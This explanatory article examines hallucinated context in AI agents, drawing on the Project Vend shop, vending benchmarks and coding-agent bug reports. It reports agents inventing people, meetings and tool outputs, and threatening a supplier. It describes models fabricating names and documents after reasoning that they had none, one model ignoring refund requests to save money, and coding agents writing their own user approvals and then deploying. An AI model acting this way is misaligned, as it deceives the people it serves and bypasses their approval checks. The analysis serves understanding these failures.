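# Hallucinated context as a cause of unintended actions by AI agents

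## What hallucinated context is, and a shop agent that showed it

AI agents are language models that can take actions, such as answering a customer, changing a price or sending a refund. They choose these actions partly based on what they take to be past events. Hallucinated context is a past event that an agent treats as real although it never happened and nobody has tried to deceive the agent. For example, an agent might refer to a conversation or an agreement that appears nowhere in the business's records, and then act on it. One of the clearest recorded cases comes from a very small shop.

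In spring 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes what happened. The shop was a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The companies told the model that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, ordered from wholesalers and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees and called it Claudius.

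The shop lost money, mostly through ordinary bad business decisions. The published chart of its net worth runs from 13 March to 17 April, according to The Decoder. The steepest fall came after the agent bought a large number of metal cubes, which it then sold for less than it had paid. The invented events cost little by comparison, but they matter because of how they arose and what the agent did with them.

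### Tools, context and notes

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it repeatedly and carries out the actions it specifies. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The surrounding software, or harness, gives the model a body of text. The model writes its next step, and the harness executes that step, adds the result to the text and sends the updated text back to the model.

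To change something outside the conversation, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details. Claudius had tools for searching the web, sending email, keeping notes, messaging customers on Slack and changing prices at the checkout. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The model had not been told that they also played the wholesaler.

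The forerunner of the office shop was Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business created by Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs. Their paper *Vending-Bench* (2025) prints a typical call, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses the "send_email" tool to order 60 units of Red Bull at $1.95 each, $117 in all. The email justifies the order by stating that 46 units are left and that six or seven sell on an average day. If the model had made up the stock figure, the order would have taken exactly the same form.

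A model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next step. It holds the instructions, the messages so far, any notes the agent has opened and the results of earlier tool calls. Past events can affect the model only through its training or its context. For example, a conversation from last Tuesday influences today's reply only if some trace of it is in the context.

Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once, and Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills. A month of Slack threads, search results and emails would have been too much for it. In the simulation, Backlund and Petersson showed the model only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or a piece of one), so older material dropped out of view. Backlund explained in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast episode with the two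 founders, that the first version of the office shop used almost the same code with the simulated parts swapped out.

The agent could write notes about things it would need later, such as the current balance or expected cash flow, and the harness stored them outside the context until the agent read them again. Each note is the model's own statement about the past, which nobody else has confirmed. When the agent reads it again, it appears in the context alongside messages from real people. After the experiment, Anthropic described learning and memory as substantial problems and suggested giving the agent a customer relationship management tool, a database where a business tracks its dealings with each customer.

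### The account, the colleague and the meeting

Claudius took payments through Venmo, a mobile payment service, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. Anthropic lists this among the shop's business mistakes and does not say whether anyone tried to pay.

The longer episode began on the afternoon of 31 March, when the agent referred to a conversation about restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. Andon Labs had no such person. When one of its actual employees pointed this out, the agent replied in an irritated tone and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign the original contract with Andon Labs.

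By the morning of 1 April, the agent was telling customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes describe a meeting with Anthropic security that never happened, in which someone told it that engineers had modified it to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave this explanation to the baffled employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

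For anyone thinking of letting an agent handle suppliers or refunds, the supplier threat and the contract signing are more instructive than the blazer, which later summaries tend to repeat. The agent made a commercial threat, to replace a supplier, in a dispute over an imagined conversation with a nonexistent person. When someone who plainly knew the facts corrected it, the agent did not return to them and instead invented a second event, the contract signing.

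The agent returned to normal because of a meeting that, like Sarah, it had hallucinated. Someone watching only its behaviour would have concluded on the afternoon of 1 April that the problem had gone away. But the agent's notes, which it kept because it could not see its whole history at once, now contained a false entry.

Anthropic did not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It noted that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive and that the agent had discovered some of this, for example that it was talking to people through Slack although its instructions referred to email. This may have contributed, but Anthropic does not claim that it did. Vending-Bench provides little evidence for another possible cause, a full context, because the day a model's memory filled up was only weakly correlated with the day its sales stopped (0.17 across nine models).

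This is also a single run of one model that is now old, and the shop's second phase already used newer Claude models. Anthropic declined to predict from it that the economy would be full of agents with identity crises. The episode shows that the failure can happen in a working business with real customers, and roughly what it looks like.

### Where the definition draws its lines

A hallucination is language model output that is not supported by the facts or by the material the model is working from. Hallucinated context is a narrower term for an earlier message, agreement, event or approval that an agent treats as real although it did not happen, or happened differently. An action's premise is the supposed fact it rests on. In the restocking dispute, the premise was something like "we have already discussed this with Sarah".

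Hallucinated context is often an ordinary mistake about a real event. Agents in Vending-Bench would place an order and receive an email confirming it, with an expected delivery date. On that date, they assumed the goods had arrived, though the delivery might not come until later that day, and gave instructions to stock the machine with products that were not yet there. The order and the email were real, but the agents had only inferred the delivery from its expected date. Backlund and Petersson found that runs usually began to go wrong this way. Instead of checking again later in the day, several of the models made long, fruitless attempts to fix a fault that did not exist.

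Researchers differ slightly on what counts as hallucinated context. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, uses the label "context hallucination" when an agent refers to information that does not appear in its instructions, the record of its steps, or anything other software returned to it. It has a separate label for made-up values such as names, identifiers and web addresses. The false Venmo account fits this second label better, because the agent invented a detail but, as far as anyone knows, did not invent an occasion when somebody gave it that detail. The two are still closely related, since an agent that tells customers to pay into an account assumes that the shop has one.

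*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as hallucinated when it is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, the interaction history or what the agent can currently observe.

Both definitions compare the agent's output with the text available to it, which works well for most purposes but not for the security meeting. When the agent wrote the meeting into its notes, nothing in its context supported the entry, so either definition would cover it. An hour later, the note was part of the available text. An agent that then told employees about the meeting would be repeating its context accurately, but the claim would still be false. A business that has to decide whether it owes somebody money needs to compare the agent's output with what actually happened, as far as it can establish that from its message logs and payment records.

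The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader category, "memorization hallucinations", in which an agent assumes that its stored memory is accurate, does not check it, and so relies on content that may be outdated, fabricated or mixed up with something else. It is useful to notice that the missing check is common to all of these, but a business would look for outdated and fabricated facts in different places, because only the outdated facts were ever true.

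### Failures that look similar

Hallucinated context is only one of several possible causes of a wrong price or an unjustified refund. Another is a bad decision based on correct information. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the United States for $15. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. It had every relevant fact right and still passed up the profit, so better records would not have helped.

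An agent using stale data relies on something that was true when it checked. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods later arrived, but the model never checked again. It wrote to the supplier every day with rising demands, and finally gave it one second to pay $30,926.50.

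Data can also be wrong from the start. According to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a subscriber a new price of $69.50 for 24 rolls, a typo for 48. The customer wrote to check, and the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong figure. The agent hadn't invented the error, which came from the company's own email.

Hallucinated context can be hard to distinguish from stale data. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines fabrications in an agent system in live use and traces all four documented incidents to bad text that the system had placed in the model's context, such as old alert messages left in the chat history or summaries from earlier days with no label showing their origin. The model then turned this text into a fluent but false account. These incidents can be described as stale data or as hallucinated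 context built from stale data. The second description seems better when the agent asserts an event that no source ever reported. Four incidents in one system are too few to show how often fabrication starts this way.

An agent can also believe in past events that never happened because a customer lied to it. During the second phase of Project Vend, the agent held a vote on a name for a new AI manager. Lukas Petersson said on the Latent Space podcast that one participant persuaded the agent that Tim Cook, then head of Apple, had agreed that every Apple employee was voting for that participant's suggestion, which promptly gained 164,000 votes. Like Sarah, those votes weren't real, but they came from a person's lie, so a defender should look at the claims customers make and at whether the agent believes them too readily.

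Planted instructions, known as prompt injection, are a technical variety of the same thing. Somebody hides a command in material the agent will read while working, such as a line of invisible text on a supplier's web page telling it to approve all refunds over $50. Zhang and colleagues mention hidden injections as a known danger but distinguish them from the situations they test, which arise in normal use without an attacker.

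Deliberate deception by the model is the hardest to distinguish from hallucinated context, because both can produce exactly the same message. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines at various companies, Andon Labs acknowledges that "deception can be hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness". Most of its agents' false statements about orders seemed unintentional to the company. Either the right information had dropped out of the agent's context or the agent had not used a tool to check, and it apologised when someone objected.

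Another case in the report looks more like deception. An Andon Labs employee asked an agent running on the model gpt-oss-20b who made sure that prices were fair. The agent described a pricing and finance team with four roles, and the employee asked for names. In its reasoning, the working text that a model writes before its answer, the model wrote that it had no names, considered placeholders and wrote that it should not fabricate real ones. It then replied with four full names, from Alex Martinez to Luis Gomez. The reasoning points towards deception because it shows that the model had written that it lacked the names before it supplied them. The reply alone would not have shown this.

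Newer models have shown a different kind of deliberate misconduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports on a simulated competition between shops in which Claude Opus 5 reasoned, in one run, that ignoring emails about refunds would save money and carried no clear penalty. It paid its customers $8.54 over six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The refund requests were real and Opus 5 took them into account in its reasoning, so its misconduct did not come from a false memory.

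Claudius was perhaps best known among its customers for letting them talk it into discounts. Employees persuaded it over Slack to give them discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and hand over free goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One of them asked whether a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic employees. The agent agreed warmly and announced that it would do away with discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Project Vend*, a blog post from the day of publication, that his first thought on reading about the set-up was that the agent would be gullible.

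Customers asked for these discounts and the agent agreed, in conversations recorded in Slack. The agent showed poor judgement, but it was right about what it had agreed to. In the accounts, though, a 25% discount that a customer talked the agent into looks the same as one the agent wrongly remembers promising, so telling them apart requires checking the messages.

### The scratched chair

A simple invented example illustrates hallucinated context. A furniture shop lets an agent answer its customer email and gives it a tool to issue refunds. A customer who bought a chair for $240 writes, "Following up about my scratched chair." The customer is honest and the chair is scratched. The customer doesn't ask for a particular sum or mention an offer.

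While working out its reply, the agent generates a statement that it promised this customer 30% back. It then calls a tool to refund the customer's card $72, which is 30% of $240. The payment goes through.

Neither the agent nor anyone at the shop made that promise. Nobody lied to the agent or planted an instruction, and it was not trying to mislead anyone. The arithmetic is correct, the refund reaches the right person, and a reasonable shop might offer 30% off for a scratch. It is unclear how much the shop has lost, since it might have offered something for the damage anyway. The agent could just as easily have wrongly recalled paying the refund already and sent the customer away with nothing, in which case the customer would probably have complained. Instead, the customer receives $72 and a courteous note describing it as the refund agreed earlier, and has little reason to write back.

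## How an agent comes to recall a conversation that did not happen

The shop in the chair example lost $72 because its agent wrote that the shop had promised 30% back. Such a claim can arise in several ways. The model may have made it up because nothing in its context recorded what the shop had offered. A real message may have dropped out of the context, or remained only in a careless summary. The agent's long-term memory may have returned an entry that was wrong, out of date or about somebody else. Or the shop may have made the promise to another customer with the same name.

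The refund looks the same in every case, but the fixes differ. Lin and colleagues describe agent hallucinations as errors that often arise spontaneously inside the agent's processing. That description fits the made-up promise well but the other cases less well, because in those the surrounding software misled the model by removing or supplying text.

### A likely fact where none was recorded

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a probable next token, given its context. When a customer's email opens with "Following up", probable replies include ones that refer to an earlier exchange, because replies to such emails usually do. If that exchange is in the context, the model can take the details from it. If it isn't, the same process still produces a plausible sum, date or name, and sometimes even the customer's next message. The reply might mention 30% off for a scratch, which is a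 discount shops do offer, and the wording doesn't show which details came from the context and which the model made up.

An agent's false account can be very detailed. One agent in the Andon Labs safety report, running on GPT-5, told co-founder Axel Backlund that it used an internal script to fill an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. Backlund said he didn't think it had such a tool. The agent replied that the script ran on a backend server and so did not appear in the list of tools visible in Slack. When he asked for the script's name and inputs, the agent gave the name "amz_cart_stager", five inputs and a checkout link that expired after 15 minutes. Backlund then threatened to shut the agent down. It offered to stop filling carts in advance but never admitted that the tool did not exist. Andon Labs thinks this looks more like deception than error, but in either case a precise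 answer is poor evidence that the agent has a record to draw on.

Luna, the agent that has run a San Francisco shop called Andon Market since April 2026, has made false claims about signing leases and ordering products. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in its public register of AI incidents, collects press reports of these claims from April. The entry's AI-generated summary calls them lies, but a false statement alone doesn't show an intent to deceive. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs rented the premises for three years and asked Luna to run a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and internet access. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Because it has a company card and places orders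 all the time, a listener would have little reason to doubt its claims.

Even a claim about what is on the shelves can be hard to judge from outside. *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* (Keegan, 2026) includes a phone conversation in which Luna listed tea among the shop's goods and put the usual margin on tea and chocolate at 30% to 40%. Andon Market's website lists art prints, books, games, candles, stationery and "artisan food", which may or may not include tea. A purchase record would settle the question, but the margin doesn't, since a model can produce a plausible margin for a product that the shop has never stocked.

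### Why guessing pays

The chair shop's agent could have replied that it did not know what the shop had offered. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an influential explanation of why models so often guess instead.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its argument with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, told to answer only if it knew, and gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned one cannot work it out.

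To make this precise, the researchers turn a pretrained model into a judge of statements. The judge accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then consider how often the judge would be wrong on an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and prove that

model's error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

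Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so |V|/|E| is small, and pretraining normally makes δ small too. Therefore, if the judge cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, the model must produce many false ones. A related result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

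These results don't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Developers could train a model to say "I don't know" more often instead of guessing during post-training, the later stage that turns it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models give developers a reason to do the opposite.

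Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than a blank. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software, so the incentive to guess extends beyond quizzes.

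Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, exceeds t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. Suppose the chair shop's agent has a 40% chance of being right that it promised 30% back. Saying so gains it an average of 0.4 points under the usual scoring, but loses it an average of 1.4 points when t is 0.75.

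Kalai and colleagues think it impractical for a general test to base the penalty on real harm, because the harm depends on the application. A single shop could at least estimate it. Suppose honouring a real promise is worth $24 in goodwill, and paying out on an imaginary one loses $72. If p is the agent's confidence that the promise is real, paying makes sense only when 24p is greater than 72(1 − p), which again means a confidence above 75%.

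### Objections to the scoring argument

The arithmetic shows that a model gains by guessing, but not that models guess for this reason. Kalai and colleagues offer proofs and a survey of benchmarks, but they do not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results. Developers can also train on something other than leaderboard scores. The paper cites several post-training methods that have reduced hallucinations, so progress is evidently possible despite the incentive.

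The remedy also depends on the model having a useful estimate of its own confidence. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards, according to OpenAI charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. A penalty set at t = 0.9 won't restrain an agent that is wrongly 95% sure it remembers a promise. Developers may also have a commercial reason to keep supplying confident answers even after the tests change, if customers prefer them to "I don't know".

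Another case from Andon Labs does not fit the comparison with exams well. Lukas Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b for its latest monthly safety inspection document, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it had no file, no function for fetching one and no way to send email. It considered asking him where the document was, but then wrote that it should comply because the user was persistent. It replied with a link to a PDF and the findings of an inspection on 31 July 2025. It also said that it had emailed him a copy.

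A guessed date might be right, but an invented web link will almost never lead to the right document, so it earns points only if the grader fails to check it. Kalai and colleagues note that four of the ten benchmarks they surveyed use language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. Andon Labs attributes such bluffing to a wish to please, and found that practically all its cases of apparent deception involved fabricating something for a customer. The two explanations are compatible, because training that rewards answers people like will also reward bluffs they do not check.

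### A sense of familiarity

Training incentives do not explain why a model declines one question and makes up an answer to the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to decline are active by default. If the question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to known names suppress those features and the model answers.

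The default stayed on for an invented name, Michael Batkin, and the model said it did not know. When the researchers then activated the features for known names, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

The mechanism can also fail without interference. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he had not written. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model could not recall one of his papers.

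Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found something similar in Google's Gemma models, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). By adjusting a model's internal recognition signals, they could make it refuse questions about things it normally recognized, or invent details about things it did not. They found these signals in the base model, before any chat training, and the same signals affected refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to reuse recognition signals that pretraining produced.

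### From birthdays to promises

A model's training text may include Kalai's birthday but not a customer's conversation with a shop last Tuesday, so the model has to read that conversation or guess what was said.

For this reason, the pretraining results do not apply well here. In an earlier version of the theory, Kalai and Vempala defined a fact as something that belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this definition ignores truth in the ordinary sense. Under it, a correct statement about last Tuesday would count as a hallucination, as would an incorrect one.

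The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but it classifies each response using only the prompt. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of a user who asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles. A promise recorded only in a message log that the model has not read is also missing from the prompt, so the theorems give no estimate of how often an agent will invent such a promise.

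The argument about scoring applies better to agents. Kalai and colleagues point out that a search tool does not remove the reward for guessing when the search gives no confident answer. An agent that searches a customer's messages and finds nothing is in that position. But unlike an exam candidate, it can often check the order database or ask the customer, and a good test for agents would give credit for doing so.

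It is less clear whether the familiarity finding applies, because those experiments asked about public figures, not earlier messages. A shop's context may contain the customer's name, the chair and the order number, but not what the shop promised. If recognising the customer suppresses the model's default of declining to answer, as recognising Karpathy's name did, the model would invent the promise. This conjecture would fit the case of Sarah, an invented person whom Claudius placed at a company it really dealt with.

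### Text that dropped out of view

In other cases the agent once had the right information. The simplest way for a harness to fit a long history into the context window is truncation, which deletes the oldest text. As newer messages arrive, a real promise can be deleted, and the model then works from what is left.

At Andon Market, Luna wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no contractual action. It recommended parting ways only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Staff at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), Employment Practices Solutions' summary of *Time*'s report on the shop, attributes the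 delay to the employee handbook having "disappeared" from the agent's working memory. Luna could evidently still find the policy when told to look.

Luna also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened, and that time it emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. A missing rota is easier to notice than a missing attendance policy, because the agent needs a name for that day's shift and does not have one.

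Luna did not invent an event in either case. Lost text leads to hallucinated context only when the model makes something up to replace it. Andon Labs' vending agents sometimes did this when customers asked about orders whose details were no longer in the context.

The model cannot distinguish a promise that the harness deleted from one that nobody made, because neither is in its context. If the chair customer writes "Following up" and the visible history starts in the middle of a conversation, the agent is right to infer that somebody said something earlier, but it makes a mistake when it fills in what they said. The harness could make this mistake less likely by marking where it removed text and giving the agent a way to retrieve it.

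Instead of simply deleting old history, many harnesses use compaction, in which a model summarizes the long history and the summary replaces it. Suppose an employee had told the chair customer, "We sometimes give 30% back for damage like this. I'll ask my manager." The model might summarize this as "Offered 30% back for scratch." The summary has the right customer, chair and percentage but omits the need for the manager's approval. When the agent next reads it, the agent treats the offer as settled and sends the customer $72. Anthropic warns in its guide to context engineering that overly aggressive compaction can discard details that only later prove important.

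Unlike truncation, which leaves a gap that the agent might notice, a bad summary puts a false statement in the context. An agent that acts on that statement is following its context faithfully, so telling it to rely only on its context would not help.

### What a memory system stores and finds

A memory system saves selected information outside the context, searches it later and puts the results back in front of the model. Lin and colleagues write the saving step as

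m(t+1) = L(m(t), a(t), o(t+1))

The rule L combines the old memory, the agent's latest action a(t) and what it observes afterwards, o(t+1), into the new memory, m(t+1). The actual state of the business affects the memory only through what the agent observes. If the agent wrongly saves "promised 30% back" on Monday, the entry will normally stay until some observation contradicts it and L removes it.

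A memory entry can be wrong from the start because the agent saved a suggestion as a decision. *Agents everywhere, memory nowhere* (Reynar, 2026) mentions that an agent may find a thread in a company's messages where somebody proposed a price that the company never adopted. If the agent saves the price without the outcome, it records an agreement that was never made.

Other entries are accurate when the agent saves them but later go out of date. Reynar, whose company sells an AI assistant, gives the hypothetical case of a company message that changes a shop's return policy without using the words "return policy". An agent handling a return searches for those words, misses the newer message and follows the old announcement. A person reading through the results might notice a surprising message, but the agent uses what matches its query.

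Keeping every entry does not solve this. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. One plausible reason is that the agent relies on an old entry when it would otherwise have had to look for an answer. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to recovering from errors or discarding information agents no longer need.

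A search can also return a correct entry about another customer. Many memory systems search by meaning. They convert the query and each entry into lists of numbers and return the entries whose numbers are closest to the query's. If the agent searches for "refund promised for scratched chair", the best match may be a note that the shop promised someone else 30% back for a scratched chair. The customer's name is a small part of the note and may have little effect on the match. If the note reaches the model without a name, the model cannot detect the mix-up. A harness can prevent many of these mix-ups by searching only the entries filed under the current customer's account.

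### Two people with one name

Filing entries by customer works only if each label belongs to one person. Andon Labs' Slack connection used to identify users to its agents only by name, so two users with the same name were hard or impossible to tell apart. Pranksters discovered this, created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's, and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because the company still required a human to complete every purchase.

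Honest customers could cause the same confusion as the pranksters' impersonation. Suppose two customers of the furniture shop are called Maria Lopez. On Monday an employee promises one of them 30% back on a scratched chair. On Thursday the other writes about a scratch on her own chair. The agent sees a single conversation with one Maria Lopez, finds a real promise in it and refunds the wrong person.

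In this case the promise is real, so a suspicious employee who searched the messages for "Maria Lopez" would find it and might approve the refund. Comparing account numbers would expose the mistake. Slack gives every account its own identifier, which the harness could pass to the model along with the name. That would distinguish the two Marias, but not a couple who share one account and have each bought a chair.

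## When the model writes the user's instructions itself

In the Maria Lopez case, the shop's agent attributed one customer's conversation to another. An agent can also mistake its own words for the user's. In several cases from 2026, coding agents wrote messages that read as though the user had typed them, then followed the instructions in them. Programmers who used agents to write and publish software reported these cases, but a shop's agent keeps its conversations in the same form.

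### One stream of text

A chat window shows separate messages, each with a sender, but the model receives a single stream of tokens. The harness adds markers to the stream to show where each turn begins and whose it is. One marker opens the user's turn and another opens the assistant's, which is the model's own. There are usually others for the operator's instructions and for tool results. Some markers are special tokens and some are ordinary words. In *Claude*, a note on the documentation for the much older Claude 2.1, Willison observed that the operator's instructions were whatever came before the first "Human" followed by a colon.

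Suppose the chair shop requires its agent to ask an employee before paying a refund. The stream contains, in order, a marker that opens the user's turn, the employee's request to deal with the scratched chair, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the agent's question, "Shall I refund $72?" The agent should next write a marker that closes its turn. When the harness detects this marker, it stops the model and waits for the employee. In the failure, the agent instead continues after its question, writes "Yes, go ahead," and calls the refund tool, although the employee has not answered.

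The model can write the employee's line because its pretraining text contained both sides of conversations, and the most likely continuation of a question is often an answer. Post-training teaches the model to stop at the end of the assistant's turn, but it can still write the user's turn.

The user label also doesn't reliably mark what a person typed. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026), one user's analysis of 88 conversations with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, counted 17,305 entries labelled as the user's. About 87% were not plausibly human input, and most of those were tool results, or templates and reminders inserted by Claude Code. A model working in such a harness regularly receives text from software where a person's reply would normally be.

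### The draft with five errors

Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes two cases from late January in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*. In one, he asked Claude Code to run a local preview of an article and tell him its five worst errors. The agent found five bad typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the typos in it.

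When Dwyer asked whether it had really just done that, the agent answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" The damage was small because the agent then corrected the typos and republished the article. Dwyer had switched off its permission prompts months before, so it didn't need his approval to publish. The invented message gave it a reason to publish despite the errors it had just listed.

In the second case, the agent failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether it should run the missing routes again. It then answered its own question with a reply Dwyer had not written, which included thanks, a remark about the best price, and a plan to check the other routes by hand on a travel website.

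He returned to the subject in April with *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), which collects cases from other users. One agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an instruction to remove a machine with an expensive AI chip, then attributed the instruction to its user. Another asked whether it should commit its progress (save the changes to the project's history) and treated its own text as the user's approval.

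Edward James Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, reported a version of this failure that occurred without a question to trigger it. He and a colleague had left Claude Code running in a loop to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, the agent sometimes wrote a message that began with "Human:". Some of these messages contained instructions to change how it monitored the training, and it followed them. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

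A commenter on Young's post described a case from the end of March in which the agent accepted that the user hadn't written a message. The agent had asked whether to commit its work and update a file of standing instructions. A notice then arrived that a background agent had finished an experiment, followed by a message agreeing to both proposals and specifying which setting to use from then on. The agent had read one file when the user interrupted to say that they hadn't typed that message. It replied that the message had only appeared to come from the user, that it would disregard it, and that it had made no changes.

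This went better than Dwyer's exchange, but it is weak evidence that the agent knew who had written the message, because the user had just told it the answer. The agent also did not say that it had written the message itself.

These reports all come from users who noticed something odd, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. Dwyer saw it several times in one day and then not for months. He suspects that people notice it mainly when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

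### Results from commands that never ran

The model can invent tool results in the same way. Claude Code often runs several tool calls at once. If one fails, the harness may cancel the others and return empty results or cancellation notices for them. According to *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), the model then sometimes writes the output it expected, such as a successful test, as though the command had run.

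The page traces this to bug reports in Claude Code's public issue tracker. The most relevant, number 63538, has a title beginning "Model fabricates tool output (and even a user instruction)", and concerns groups of calls that the harness had partly cancelled. Number 63884 describes Opus 4.8 reporting results before parallel tasks had finished. By 3 June 2026 the two reports had 15 and 11 reactions from other users, which shows little more than that some people recognised the problem. The page's author also sells a handbook on false claims of success by Claude Code, and so has an interest in the problem seeming common.

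Models can also hallucinate context without a cancelled call. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, mentions prompts that asked for work with tools the model did not have. Given such prompts, earlier Claude models frequently wrote both the tool call and its result, as if a database or command line had responded.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding assistants, classifies 53 incidents as fabricated evidence, such as fake terminal logs. In one of them, an agent caused a crash and then produced a false history of changes to the code. Similarly, a shop's agent might write a refund request that never reaches the payment system, then add "Refund of $72 completed" itself, so the customer would get a confirmation but not the money.

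### Harness or model

Dwyer at first blamed the harness, which he thought was labelling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. That would explain why the agent was so sure that he had spoken. He later added that several readers doubted this, because people had seen similar mistakes with other models and in other interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The wording also fits his theory poorly, since "That's enough, thanks!" sounds more like a satisfied user than a model's reasoning.

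In a June 2026 release note, however, Anthropic reported a real labelling fault in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and other software as keyboard input. After the fix, these messages no longer counted as approval for a pending action in auto mode, in which the agent works with fewer interruptions. Anthropic later addressed invented approvals by making notices about background tasks state that no human input has occurred, a change its release note describes as "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on".

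These were two of many such changes. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026) reviews 58 releases between 21 May and 19 July and describes several updates that separate a person's approval from everything else. For example, a message relayed from another session no longer carries the user's authority, and one agent can assign work to another but can't approve an action on the user's behalf.

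The second release note closely fits the commenter's case, in which a background notice arrived just before the model invented the user's consent. The most likely explanation seems to be that the harness put an automatic message where the user's reply belonged, and the model supplied the reply it expected to find. If so, better labelling would remove a trigger, but the model could still write the user's part.

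Staff at Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, confirmed a similar combination of faults. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user of Claude Opus 4.7 reported that the agent had offered a choice of options and then acted on a message the user had not sent. The message said "I choose B" in Chinese and included a date and time. The staff found that Cursor's software was wrongly telling the model to continue after replies that were already complete. Separately, the model was repeating the markers that surround user messages, which made its output look like a real user message. Cursor later reported that the first fault had become much less common and that it was still tracking the second.

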